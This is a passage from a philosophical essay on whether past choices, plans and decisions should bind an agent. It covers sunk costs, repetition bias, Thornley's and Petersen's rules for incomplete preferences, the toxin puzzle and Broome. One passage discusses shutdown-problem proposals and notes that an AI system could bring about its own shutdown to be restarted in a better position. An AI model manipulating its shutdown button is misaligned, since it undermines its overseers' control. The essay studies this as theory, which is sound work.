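| The project is worth 7 or 12 | 34% | 43% |

The top row shows a plain mistake. A project worth 12 is worth finishing for 10 whatever it cost to start, but students who had paid more were much less likely to finish. The 9-percentage-point difference in the bottom row is in the direction the theory predicts but isn't statistically significant. Baliga and Ely argue that the bias in the top row offset part of the memory effect, which is 41 points and highly significant after subtracting that bias. Among students who always finished when they knew the project was worth 12, the completion rates were 32% and 50%, a difference that just misses the usual threshold for significance.

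I would not rely on the 41-point figure, because it depends on the assumption that the bias in the top row is just as strong when students don't know the value.

Students who drew the full inference would have finished every project they had paid 6 for, but they finished fewer than half. Some may have doubted their own record, and they would have had good reason to if they had sometimes paid 6 for a project worth 7.

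Baliga and Ely also apply the model to organisations, where the person who made a decision has often left. When Lou Gerstner took over IBM in 1993, he continued the restructuring plans of his predecessor, John Akers. Baliga and Ely suggest that the plans preserved information that IBM otherwise lost when Akers left. This is one interpretation of a single case, but it fits the idea that a record can be good evidence whoever made it.

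### Repetition without reasons

People also seem to repeat choices when there is little to infer from them. Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025), in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, ran nine new tasks with 351 people and reanalysed six existing datasets with another 350. In a typical task, participants learned by trial and error to choose between options A and B, and separately between C and D. They then had to choose between A and C for the first time.

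In one group of tasks, people chose between A and B, and separately between C and D. A and C paid out equally often, but D was much worse than B. When A and C later appeared together, 73% of people chose C. A popular explanation is that people learn how much better an option is than its alternative, and C's advantage over D was larger than A's over B. However, people had also chosen C more often than A, because C was so clearly the better option in its pair.

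Wagner and colleagues designed another task to separate these explanations. C still had a bigger advantage over D than A had over B, but people chose between A and B 50 times and between C and D only 30 times. They therefore chose A more often than C during learning, and this time 71% preferred A to C.

This result doesn't completely rule out a role for information. The participants saw the results of both options every time, so they also had more evidence about A. That evidence didn't show that A was better, but some people may prefer the option they know more about. Wagner and colleagues found that people's estimates of an option's value varied less when they had chosen it more often, and that people rated such options more highly than equally good ones they had chosen less.

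Their own explanation is a repetition bias, R, which starts afresh in each task and changes after every choice:

- For the chosen option, R increases by η(1 − R).
- For the other options in that set, R decreases by ηR.

Here η is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the bias changes. The model adds R to what the person has learned about an option's rewards, and the person is more likely to choose the option with the higher total next. Rewards have no direct effect on R, so choosing an option makes it more attractive even if it brings no reward. This model fitted the data best in 12 of the 15 datasets. Legler, Cuevas Rivera and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*, found a similar bias for whole sequences of actions in a study of 70 people.

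The tasks that Wagner and colleagues analysed all had fixed payoffs, conditions in which Hirshleifer and Welch would expect sticking to old choices to work well. Someone who treats past choices as evidence should rely on them less as conditions become more volatile. It isn't known whether the repetition bias weakens in the same way, so it would be useful to repeat the experiments with changing payoffs.

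*By Force of Habit* (Moran, Fosset and colleagues, 2020) models the effect of pure habit on choice. All the restaurants in the model start out equally good, but each time you eat at one you like it a little more, and this effect fades with time. If it fades slowly enough, there is a real chance that you will go to the same restaurant forever. Every visit strengthens the habit, whereas the forgetful executive has no more reason to continue after her tenth decision to do so than she had after her first.

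### A language model shown its own answer

The effect of remembering a choice is hard to study in people, because an experimenter can't easily make someone forget an answer they have just given. With a language model, the experimenter can leave the answer out of the text the model receives. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used this method in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* to separate the effect of seeing the earlier answer from the effect of whatever produced it.

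Experimenters asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two numbers was the latitude of a given city. They then asked the question again, either showing the model its earlier answer or replacing that answer with "xx". The second prompt also described advice from another language model and said how accurate that model supposedly was. The adviser didn't exist, so the experimenters could make it agree, disagree or give no answer.

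Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its earlier answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed its answer 85.0% of the time with the earlier answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible. When the adviser gave no answer and the earlier answer was visible, Gemma never changed its answer.

Changing less often can be reasonable. Gemma's answers are partly random, so if it rates two options as about equally likely to be correct, its answer may vary, and keeping the first one does no harm. The effect on its confidence is harder to justify. Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma with an ideal observer that starts from Gemma's initial confidence and updates by Bayes' rule. With no advice and the earlier answer hidden, the two matched almost exactly. When the earlier answer was visible, Gemma's confidence was about 21 percentage points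 too high on average. Gemma had the same training and the same question both times, so the earlier answer wasn't evidence of reasons it had since forgotten.

In a simpler task, Gemma had to identify which of two numbers was even, and Kumaran and colleagues sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own correct answer, so it was not just copying what it was shown. It did not resist advice in general either. When its earlier answer was hidden and the adviser disagreed, its confidence moved about two and a half times as far as it should have. GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models, also changed their answers less often when those answers were visible to them. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

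### Telling trust from habit

The executive is justified in trusting her record because she has forgotten something, because she would have decided differently if the forecast had been unfavourable, and because conditions probably haven't changed much since. If any of these conditions doesn't hold, she should give the record less weight. Gemma's extra confidence doesn't meet the first condition, since Gemma had nothing to forget.

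One way to test for a habit is to show the agent its original reasons. If the executive finds the old forecast and it was unfavourable, she should conclude that she started by mistake and stop counting her decision in the project's favour. If she still wants to continue because she started, she is no longer relying on evidence. Another test is to imagine that an equally careful colleague had made the decision instead. Her colleague's decision would be equally good evidence, so any additional loyalty to her own needs a different justification.

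An agent also has to realise that it forgets. *Limited Memory, Learning, and Stochastic Choice* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2026) models agents who recall a random sample of their experiences and treat that sample as their whole experience. Such an agent may avoid a risky option one week because it recalls only failures, and return to it the next week when it recalls successes. It doesn't suspect that it has forgotten any of its reasons, so it never asks why it chose the option so often before.

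Habits can still be useful. Baliga and Ely suggest that a tendency to take account of sunk costs may have developed because it usually makes up for poor memory. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026) reports that people suppressed a habit when it conflicted with their goals and used it when the two agreed. But a habit that helps overall can be wrong in a particular case. The students who abandoned projects they could see were worth finishing had not forgotten anything that the habit could make up for.

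Treating choices as evidence does little to explain what would be wrong with Abraham turning back. If he remembers everything, he learns nothing from the fact that he set out. Suppose instead that he reaches the mountain having forgotten his reasons, and knows only that he chose to come. He can infer that he didn't prefer staying at home to obeying God. But he had a preferential gap between the two, so he might just as easily have stayed. His choice is therefore no evidence that he thought obeying was better, and on this view he may still take Isaac home.

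## The view that rejected options rule out worse ones

Suppose that, as in the Single-Souring Money Pump, an agent turns down A in favour of B and can then swap B for A-, the worse version of A. If only the options ahead matter, the agent is allowed to swap. Elliott Thornley, whose essay on coherence theorems is the source of the Fabergé egg example, thinks an agent that has turned down some option X should not later choose anything it considers strictly worse than X. This agent turned down A and prefers A to A-, so it has to keep B.

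An agent that follows the rule can end up with A or B, but never with A-. The rule constrains only an agent that turned A down and remembers doing so, so it does not constrain the Abraham whom the angel carried.

Thornley uses the rule to answer money-pump arguments for completeness, the axiom that an agent has no preferential gaps. Gustafsson defends completeness as a requirement of rationality, and his money pumps for the other axioms he defends assume it. If agents with gaps can avoid money pumps without giving anything up, that weakens the case for completeness and the arguments that assume it.

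### Why the rule never requires acting against a preference

An agent with cyclic preferences can also escape a money pump by remembering a plan and sticking to it, but at some point it has to refuse an option it prefers. Thornley argues that agents with gaps never have to do this. His proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows the whole decision tree, and that it can predict its later choices by backward induction.

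Suppose the agent turns down X and goes on to a node where it must choose between Y and Z.

1. At least one of Y and Z is not worse than X. If both were worse, the agent would have foreseen this and taken X.
2. Suppose the rule now makes the agent act against a preference. Then it must forbid one option, say Y, and leave the agent with Z, although the agent prefers Y to Z.
3. The rule forbids Y only if the agent prefers X to Y.
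4. By transitivity, the agent also prefers X to Z. Both options are then worse than X, which contradicts the first step.

The argument also works when the second node has more than two options. If the rule allows Z, then Z is not worse than X, so any option the agent prefers to Z is not worse than X either, and the rule allows it too.

An agent that turns down several options in a row can reach a point where the rule forbids every option left. Suppose the agent can take A, or else take B, or else choose between A- and B-, and it has a gap between either version of A and either version of B. It turns down A because B is still available. If it then compares B only with the options at the last node, it may turn down B too, because A- is not worse than B. The rule now forbids both A- and B-, since each is worse than an option it turned down. The agent can avoid this by taking the rule into account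 when it plans from the beginning, in which case it will stop at A or B.

Chance can also make it unclear which options are worse than a rejected one. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, imagines a consumer who likes both apples and oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. A gamble gives her an even chance of gaining four apples and losing two oranges, or of gaining four oranges and losing two apples. On average she gains one of each, which she would prefer to what she has now. But she doesn't prefer either possible result to what she has now, so it seems odd to prefer the gamble.

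Suppose she turns down the gamble for some third option, and can later swap that option for her original fruit. If she goes by the average, her original fruit is worse than the gamble she rejected, so Thornley's rule forbids the swap. If she goes by the actual results, the rule allows it. Lederman proves that going by the actual results conflicts with the independence axiom, given some natural assumptions about her gaps. Thornley's rule doesn't settle whether to give up the axiom or that way of comparing options, so two agents could both follow the rule and disagree about what their past choices rule out.

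### Trading only for something better

The alignment researcher John Wentworth suggested a simpler rule that doesn't require any memory of past choices. Under this rule, an agent accepts a trade only if it strictly prefers what it would get to what it has. An agent that holds A will refuse to swap it for B, so it never gets the chance to swap B for A-.

This rule fails if the decision tree ends with an improvement. Suppose the agent can swap A for B, and then B for A+, a slightly better version of A. It refuses the first trade because it doesn't prefer B to A, so it keeps A when it could have had A+.

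Thornley's answer is to apply the same idea to options that lie ahead. An agent that can foresee a way to get A+ should not settle for A. It therefore accepts B, and then it can either keep B or take A+, since it has no preference between them. The final results that each approach allows are:

| How the agent deals with gaps | A for B, then B for A- | A for B, then B for A+ |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses freely whenever it has a gap | A, B or A- | A, B or A+ |
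| Trades only for something it prefers (Wentworth) | A | A |
| Avoids anything worse than an option it rejected or can foresee (Thornley) | A or B | B or A+ |

The results to avoid are A- in the first tree and A in the second. Only Thornley's approach avoids both.

### Petersen's formal rule

Sami Petersen has developed these ideas into a formal rule called dynamic strong maximality. It compares plans, which specify what the agent would do at every node it might reach. At each node, the agent narrows down the plans still open to it in two steps:

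1. It discards any plan that it likes strictly less than another available plan. If it is indifferent between a discarded plan and one that remains, it discards that one too, and it repeats this until there is nothing left to discard. The remaining plans are "strongly maximal".
2. It discards any remaining plan that was not strongly maximal at an earlier node where another of the remaining plans was.

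In the tree that ends with A-, the agent starts with plans that lead to A, B and A-. The plans for A and B are strongly maximal, but the plan for A- isn't, because A is better. Once the agent has swapped A for B, only B and A- are available, and both pass the first step because the agent has a preferential gap between them. The second step then eliminates A-, because the plan for B was strongly maximal at the start and the plan for A- wasn't. The agent needs to know how it got to this node to apply the second step.

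Petersen assumes only that if an agent likes each option in a chain at least as much as the next, it doesn't strictly prefer the last option to the first. This is a weaker condition than transitivity. He proves that an agent that satisfies it and follows the rule never ends up with something worse than it knew it could have had. The result extends to decision trees with chance events, where the agent never follows a plan that was worse than another at the outset.

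The proof works for agents that make a new plan at every node and for agents that use backward induction. If there are chance events, the proof for agents that replan also requires that the probabilities not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. But an agent that uses backward induction with only the first step can do worse than it had to, so the comparison with earlier nodes is essential.

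Gustafsson tries to force agents with gaps into a loss by adding a principle of precaution. Roughly, an agent should avoid a situation in which it could make itself worse off but not better off, even if the later choice is entirely up to it. An agent that follows this principle may pay to stay out. This precaution seems strange for an agent that knows it will follow Thornley's rule, because it can enter the situation and then not make the bad choice.

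### Trammelling

The main objection to these rules is that they seem to fill in the agent's missing preferences. An agent that has turned down A for B will always keep B if the alternative is A-, which is worse than A, so to an observer it appears to prefer B to A-. Every further refusal can add another constraint, so an agent with a long history and a good memory might end up acting as if its preferences were complete. Philosophers and AI researchers call this trammelling. If it happens, the agent's past choices constrain it much as the missing preferences would, and it hardly matters that its preferences are still incomplete.

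This matters to some proposals for AI systems that don't resist shutdown. These proposals rely on a stable preferential gap between earlier and later shutdown, so that the system has no reason to press or block the shutdown button. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that technical solutions to this problem greatly reduce performance, and that the arguments that we need them require further assumptions and evidence.

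Thornley replies that whether the agent has acquired a new preference depends on what a preference is. If preferring B to A- just means reliably choosing B, it has. But one might also expect an agent with this preference to take opportunities to make B more likely and A- less likely, which an agent that merely follows the rule doesn't have to do. The drawback of this reply is that an exploiter could offer the agent two gambles with different chances of B and A- instead of a direct choice between them. If the agent doesn't care which gamble it gets, it may accept a needlessly high chance of A-.

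Petersen replies that we should distinguish what an agent may choose from what it actually chooses. He imagines a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it preferred the hay all along, since it could just as well have gone to the water. In the same way, an agent that keeps B is carrying out one of the plans open to it at the start, and those plans never included A-, because A was better.

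An agent with gaps in its preferences can also choose in ways that no agent with complete preferences can. Suppose an agent has a gap between every version of A and every version of B. It might choose either A+ or B when offered A, A+ and B. An agent with complete preferences that might choose either one would have to be indifferent between them. It would then prefer B+ to A+, because B+ is better than B, so it would never choose A+ when offered A+, B and B+. The agent with gaps might still choose A+ from those options.

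However, this test compares what the agent might do in two separate choices. A critic can reply that any single history of choices fits some complete set of preferences. For example, an agent might swap A for B, swap B back for A, and then refuse to swap A for B+. These choices suggest gaps in the agent's preferences, but an agent that liked A best could have made them too if it didn't mind temporarily holding B.

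Both sides are right about the cases they describe. Before the agent has made any choices, its gaps make a real difference to what it might do. But people who deal with an agent after it has made many choices may care more about what it will do from then on than about how it could have developed differently.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes how people often seem to choose in two stages, first finding the options that are not worse than any other and then using a secondary criterion to pick one. A rational person who chooses this way can look less than fully rational to an observer who assumes that the person's preferences are complete. Thornley's rule works as a secondary criterion that depends on the agent's history, so an observer who doesn't know that history will misjudge what the agent prefers.

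### Options that come as a surprise

Petersen's distinction works less well if the agent didn't know which options it would get later. Suppose it chooses B over A, believing this is its last choice, and then unexpectedly gets the chance to swap B for A-. It never had a plan that took A- into account. If it refuses because it could have had A, its past choice determines a comparison that its preferences leave open. Petersen accepts that this is a form of trammelling but proves that there is a limit to it.

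The proof divides all options into classes, so that the agent can compare two options exactly when they belong to the same class. One class might contain legal careers ranked by salary, and another might contain musical careers ranked the same way. No past choice can rule out the best option in either class, because the agent never turned down anything better. So the agent can always choose between the best legal career and the best musical one, if both are available. At least as many options stay open in this way as there are classes.

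This is only partly reassuring, because few real gaps have this structure. Lederman notes that people who defend incomplete preferences generally think a big enough improvement would make one option preferable. For example, someone who can't compare an ordinary legal career with a musical one may still prefer a legal career that pays ten times as much to either of them. These three careers can't be sorted into separate classes, so Petersen's limit doesn't apply to her.

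### Whether the agent would pay to complete its preferences

Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents with gaps would want to remove them in advance. They describe two people who have to agree on a pizza and can each veto any trade. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one ranks anchovy below both toppings and the other ranks it above both. So the pair refuses to trade mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for pepperoni, and can get stuck with mushroom. They could do better by agreeing beforehand to give up some vetoes.

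Suppose, for example, that they face 100 situations. In 60 of them they have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and in the other 40 they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. If they agree to accept two thirds of the first trades and all of the second, the results are:

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| They veto every trade | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| They make the agreement | 20 | 40 | 40 |

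They have anchovy as often as before, but 40 of their mushroom pizzas are now pepperoni, which they both prefer. A single agent with the same gaps in its preferences could make the same improvement by committing to more complete ones, so it should be willing to pay a small fee to do so. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences of this kind tend not to last.

Thornley's main reply is that this argument assumes an agent that trades only for something it prefers. An agent that can see a route from A through B to A+ will accept B anyway, so it doesn't need to change its preferences first. An agent that can't see the route doesn't know it is missing anything, so it has no reason to change them either. A designer who could predict the agent's future trades might want to give it complete preferences, but that doesn't mean the agent would want them for itself.

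Even the designer's case for completeness depends on which trades are likely. Suppose a short-sighted agent starts with a choice between A and B, and picks A with probability p. Half the time, only choosing B would lead to A+, so picking A is a mistake. The other half of the time, only choosing A would lead to B+, so picking B is a mistake. Its chance of making a mistake is

0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5,

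whatever p is. Making the agent always choose A, or always choose B, would achieve nothing. If the first situation has a probability of 60%, making it always choose B reduces the chance of a mistake to 40%. Teaching it to look ahead would reduce the chance to zero.

Wentworth objects that an agent that looks ahead may still not know exactly which trades it will be able to make. Thornley replies that it can treat the uncertain trades as chance events. If the agent has an even chance of being able to swap B for A+ later, accepting B now is a gamble that might lead to A+, and the agent may have a preferential gap between this gamble and A. For example, someone might have no preference between a career in accounting and a gamble that will probably lead to a career in music but might lead to the same accounting career with an extra dollar of salary.

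One could insist that the agent must prefer the gamble, because its result might be better than A and is never worse. But this principle leads to cyclic preferences. It requires an agent with a gap between every version of A and every version of B to prefer:

- B to a gamble between B- and A+;
- that gamble to A;
- A to a gamble between A- and B+;
- that gamble to B.

The weaker Never Worse Principle says only that you shouldn't disprefer an option that never does worse than the alternative. *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* argues that any plausible theory for agents with incomplete preferences will violate transitivity if it includes this principle, and that this exposes those agents to a more serious money pump than the one for completeness. Thornley's proof assumes transitivity, so he has to reject the Never Worse Principle if he wants to extend the proof to gambles.

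I think Thornley's replies show that an agent with gaps has no need to make sacrifices to remove them, but not that it would want to keep them. Thornley accepts that replacing a gap with a preference for B over A would never make the agent do anything it now considers worse, so the agent may not object to the change. This is awkward for anyone who wants to build a system whose gaps will last.

In the tree that ends with A+, an agent that follows Thornley's approach will always accept B at the first step, although it has no preference between A and B, because it can then get A+ later. This isn't irrational, but it is a problem if an AI system keeps running in A and A+ and shuts down in B. The system would then bring about its own shutdown in order to be restarted in a better position. Wentworth's rule would prevent this, but only by making the agent miss out on A+. Thornley's shutdown proposal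 includes further conditions meant to stop a system from manipulating the shutdown button.

### Yan's three principles

Thornley's rule gives an agent a way to avoid A-, but it is a further question whether an agent that ends up with A- has been any less rational. Yan (2022), in *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice*, argues that it hasn't. His argument starts from three principles that all seem plausible:

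- The money-pump principle: if there is no risk involved, it is less rational to carry out a sequence of choices that you know will end worse than another available sequence than to carry out one that you don't know will end worse than any other.
- The sequence principle: one sequence can be more rational than another only if some of the choices in it are more rational.
- The availability principle: if only the value of the options matters, one option can be more rational than another only if some difference in value between the options now available favours it.

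These principles can't all be true. Suppose you have a preferential gap between coffee and tea. You turn down an excellent tea for an ordinary coffee, and can then swap the coffee for an ordinary tea. By the money-pump principle, swapping is less rational than keeping the coffee, because you could have had the excellent tea. Your first choice is the same either way, so by the sequence principle, keeping the coffee must be the more rational second choice.

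Suppose you turn down an excellent coffee for an ordinary tea, and can then swap the tea for an ordinary coffee. By the same reasoning, the tea must be the more rational option. But the second choice is between the same two drinks in both cases. By the availability principle, one difference in value would have to favour the coffee and another would have to favour the tea, which is impossible.

One way out is to reject the sequence principle and say that each choice is rational, although the two together are not. Yan asks what you should do, all things considered, when you have the ordinary coffee and can swap it for the ordinary tea. If there is no answer, you have conflicting assessments and no way to decide between them. If the answer always follows the assessment of the single choice, the assessment of the sequence never affects what you should do. If it sometimes follows the assessment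 of the sequence, a drink that is no longer available affects which of the other two you should choose, so you have rejected the availability principle as well.

Thornley's rule fits better with rejecting the availability principle directly. Yan replies with the familiar objection that this honors sunk costs. In an example he borrows, Hillary has paid for half of a canal. Her spending gives her no reason to finish it if a natural half-canal wouldn't be worth finishing. He thinks the excellent tea should count for no more than the money Hillary spent.

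A natural answer is that the cases differ because Hillary makes herself worse off by finishing the canal, whereas someone who keeps the coffee doesn't choose anything worse than the tea, so the rejected option only breaks a tie. Yan accepts the difference, but thinks it shows only that you may break the tie this way. If finishing the canal and abandoning it were equally good, Hillary could finish it because she had already built half, just as she could toss a coin, but it would be too strong to say that she had to.

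He therefore rejects the money-pump principle. To defend this, he describes two parents who, unlike Rabinowicz's married couple, want the same things for their child. The first parent chooses a drink, and the second decides whether to swap it for a slightly worse version of the other drink. Whatever one parent does, the other can't get a result they prefer by acting differently. Neither parent is irrational, even if the child ends up with a worse drink than they could have given her. Yan argues that replacing the two parents with one person at two different times changes nothing important.

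Yan compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off than they could have been. But a player in that dilemma does worse by cooperating, whatever the other player does. The second parent can avoid the bad result without losing anything, and can see which drink the first parent turned down. If the parents kept making swaps like this, we would probably think something was wrong with how they made decisions together. Yan himself expects most people to advise someone in this position to pick a drink and stick with it. He stipulates that the person can't commit herself to a plan, which rules out one of the most obvious ways to follow that advice.

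His conclusion is easier to accept if gaps are a kind of ignorance, where one drink is in fact better but you can't tell which. If the tea is better, swapping your ordinary coffee for an ordinary tea is an improvement, even though you turned down a better tea earlier. So if rationality depends on which drink is actually better, the apparent mistake may be more rational than keeping the coffee. This defence doesn't help someone who thinks that neither drink is better and that they aren't equally good.

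Thornley and Yan disagree less than they may seem to. Thornley wants to show that capable agents with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated sequences. For that, agents only need to be permitted to follow his rule, and Yan accepts that they are. Anyone who thinks taking A- would be a mistake needs the stronger claim that the agent must follow the rule, and has to explain how an option that is no longer available can make one of two otherwise permissible choices irrational. The proof that the rule never requires acting against a preference doesn't explain this, because tossing a coin whenever one has a preferential gap never requires it either.

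## The view that decisions and plans bind

Besides passing up the chance to stay at home, Abraham may have made up his mind. If decisions bind, his decision puts some rational pressure on him to go on, whatever options he rejected along the way.

Two more versions of the story show how this differs from Thornley's rule. Suppose Abraham resolves one evening to obey God, and the angel carries him and Isaac to the mountain that night. He never turned A down by setting out, so Thornley's rule leaves him free to take Isaac home, but he still has his resolution. Now suppose he sets out without having decided about the sacrifice, meaning to think about it on the way. He has turned A down, so Thornley's rule forbids him to turn back, even though he has made no plan that rules it out.

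### Why planners stick to their plans

In Michael Bratman's planning theory, plans filter out conflicting options, and they are of little use to an agent who keeps reconsidering them. *A counterfactual account of diachronic structural rationality* (Altner, 2021) gives the example of Ann, who intends to spend the summer in South Korea. She stops thinking about a hiking trip in Sweden, and her colleague Bob books his own holiday around hers.

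Bratman holds that planners are under general rational pressure to stick to a plan as long as there is no problem with it. He also thinks they should consider how they will see matters when the plan is finished. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this "no-regret condition" with Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to go one higher. At the top he would have $10 million and be in agony.

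Suppose he plans to stop at 50. When he gets there, he will prefer 51. If that is enough to make him drop the plan, it will be enough again at 51, and he can foresee how much he will regret where this leads. Bratman concludes that he should stop at 50 as planned. (He doesn't treat regret as decisive in every case, because it can be misguided.)

In more recent work, Bratman has moved away from the view that a planner must act against his present preferences, and suggests that there may be rational pressure to change them instead. This raises the same question Gustafsson asked about the agent with cyclic preferences, namely why a past plan should change what anyone wants now.

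The no-regret condition gives Abraham little reason to continue. If he turns back, he will regret having set out, but he needn't regret having dropped the plan, because he has no preference between A- and B. Only the general pressure to keep to plans counts against turning back.

### The toxin puzzle

Edward McClennen and David Gauthier make the stronger claim that you should carry out a plan that it was rational to adopt, even if you would now prefer to do something else. This is called resolute choice, and its hardest test is a puzzle that Gregory Kavka published in 1983.

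A billionaire shows you a toxin that will make you painfully ill for a day and do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to keep the money. You may not hire a hypnotist or arrange a penalty for backing out. Most people would happily drink the toxin for $1 million, but the money is hard to get:

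1. By tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill.
2. You will therefore have no reason to drink, and you probably won't.
3. You can see this tonight, and you can't intend to do something you are confident you won't do.

Gauthier and McClennen reply that being rational means deliberating in the way that serves you best, which isn't always picking the best act each time. Someone who reliably carries out plans she did well to adopt can form the intention to drink the toxin. She ends up with $1 million and a day of illness, whereas someone who always picks the best act gets nothing. They conclude that rationality requires her to drink it.

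Gauthier also has a test for when to continue with a plan, which Altner discusses. You compare what you can expect from continuing with what you could have expected if you had never adopted the plan. Drinking the toxin passes, because $1 million and a day of illness is better than neither. (Keeping the money without drinking the toxin would be better still, but the test doesn't include that option.) Suppose instead that you threaten a rival with a price war that would ruin you both, and he ignores you. Starting the war fails the test because it would leave you worse off than if you had never made the threat, so you may drop the threat.

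This argument shows that it is useful to be someone who would drink, but a disposition can be useful and still be irrational. In an example from Derek Parfit, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence isn't. Drinking the toxin might be irrational in the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers widely agree that the self-torturer should stop, but not that anyone should drink the toxin. Bratman's test also distinguishes the two cases, because someone who drinks will regret it the next day.

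Gauthier's test doesn't settle whether Abraham should continue with his plan. Continuing leads to B, and if he had never made the plan he would have had A. He has no preference between A and B, so he can't expect to do better or worse by continuing. If his plan binds him, it can't be because the plan has made him better off.

### Why a decision is not a reason

The simplest explanation of why decisions bind would be that deciding to do something gives you a reason to do it. Cullity (2008), in *Decisions, Reasons and Rationality*, illustrates the bootstrapping objection to this view with an example. Your doctor convinces you that a drug will cure you, but it will actually harm you. You falsely believe there is a reason to take it, so you decide to take it. If deciding gave you a reason, your decision would make that false belief true.

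The new reason your decision creates may be too weak to outweigh the drug's harm, but however weak it is, we can imagine a milder drug whose harm it does outweigh. Before you decided to take this milder drug, you ought not to have taken it, and now you ought to, only because you made the mistake of deciding to.

Cullity accepts that decisions can affect reasons in other ways. If you are already in the queue when you notice that another toothpaste is 5 cents cheaper, it may not be worth going back. When a group decides something by a fair procedure, fairness can give it a reason to respect the result. And suppose you can holiday in Tasmania or Melbourne, neither is better, and you shouldn't try to do both. Once you choose Tasmania, you no longer have sufficient reason to take a map of Melbourne.

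The holiday is the closest of these to Abraham's situation. As long as he intends to go through with the sacrifice, he has reason to bring wood for the fire, but that doesn't explain why he shouldn't change his mind.

### Broome's requirement of consistency

Broome thinks that intentions matter to rationality without being reasons. The central example in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?* (Broome 2005) is a requirement about means and ends. Rationality requires that, if you intend an end and believe that some means is necessary for it, you intend the means. You can satisfy this requirement by intending the means or by giving up the end.

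Broome thinks it is a fallacy to infer that you have a reason to take the means from the fact that you intend the end. Bachelors are necessarily unmarried, but it doesn't follow that Tom, who is a bachelor, is necessarily unmarried, since he could have married. Similarly, a requirement on the combination of two attitudes needn't give you a reason for either of them.

Broome earlier said that you "ought" to satisfy such requirements. He withdrew this in 2005 and said he didn't know whether rationality always gives us a reason to do what it requires. Cullity's variant of the toxin puzzle shows why it might not. In it, a pill makes you intend to drink the toxin and believe that you must pick up the bottle to do so, but leaves you with no intention of picking it up. This state is irrational, but it would win you $1 million without making you ill, so you should take the pill.

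Broome applied the same approach to past decisions in *Are Intentions Reasons?*. If you intend to do something, you must either do it or repudiate the intention, and you don't need a reason to repudiate it. If Abraham left home intending to sacrifice Isaac, he can't just turn back while still intending to do it. But he can decide against the sacrifice and take Isaac home.

This avoids bootstrapping, but it does little to protect Abraham from ending up with A-, the outcome that made his story a problem. He gets A- whether he drifts home or decides to go home, and Broome faults him only for drifting.

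Altner thinks Broome's requirement leaves rational agents too free. He adapts a case from Sartre, in which a student, whom he calls Paula, must choose between joining the Free French and caring for her elderly mother. In the evening she feels guilty about her mother and reverses her decision to fight, and in the morning she feels guilty about her country and changes back. Every reversal is a proper reconsideration, so the requirement allows all of them, but Paula may keep changing her mind until it is too late to do either.

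Altner proposes that new information justifies reconsidering a decision only if it would have changed your overall assessment when you first decided. A sudden decline in the health of Paula's mother would qualify, but Paula's guilt wouldn't if she already knew how much both options mattered to her. Abraham learns nothing on the road, so under this rule he shouldn't reconsider and has to go through with the killing.

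The rule also demands a lot of memory. Paula has to remember what she took into account, or she can't tell whether a fact would have made a difference. A note saying only "join the Free French" wouldn't be enough.

### Leaving a question closed

Richard Holton gives a more practical reason for sticking to decisions. In a 2009 passage quoted in Tenenbaum's *Minimalism about Intention*, he points out that gathering information and reasoning both take time and effort. People therefore need a way to store a decision and act on it the next day without repeating that work.

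Leaving a decision closed is especially useful when you expect your judgement to change for the worse. *Diachronic Requirements on Practical Commitments* (Del Corral, 2015) gives the example of someone who has decided to diet and is now looking at a piece of cake. If she reopens the question, she may sincerely conclude that today should be an exception. If she leaves it closed, she never reaches that conclusion, so she can refuse the cake without acting against her own judgement. This is an advantage over resolute choice, in which the agent knows that it would now prefer something else.

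Del Corral thinks reopening the question would be imprudent but wouldn't violate a requirement of rationality. Holton's rules for when to reconsider are rules of thumb, and they suit decisions about dieting better than Abraham's decision to kill his son. Saving the effort of thinking again is a weak reason for Abraham not to reconsider, and nothing in the story suggests that his judgment is worse at the mountain than it was at home.

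### Tenenbaum's case for doing without special rules

Sergio Tenenbaum doubts that intentions about the future create any rational requirements of their own. He thinks the requirements on what we are doing now and on our judgements about what is good or worth doing are enough.

One of Tenenbaum's examples is a fork in the road where both branches are equally good. You decide in advance to go left, so that you won't have to think about it with impatient drivers behind you. When you get there, you turn right, either because you have forgotten your decision or because you drop it for no reason. You arrive just as quickly, and he sees nothing irrational in either case. Intentions usually persist until we act on them, and he thinks this is enough to make them useful, without a rule that they must persist.

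His harder case has the same structure as Abraham's. Larry can't rank being a professional footballer against being a stay-at-home father, and a difference of $200 wouldn't change that. He decides on football and buys a ball and net for $200. The next day he abandons the idea and spends another $200 on a DVD about being a stay-at-home father. Broome would require Larry to repudiate his first intention, but Tenenbaum thinks it is enough that Larry has stopped pursuing football.

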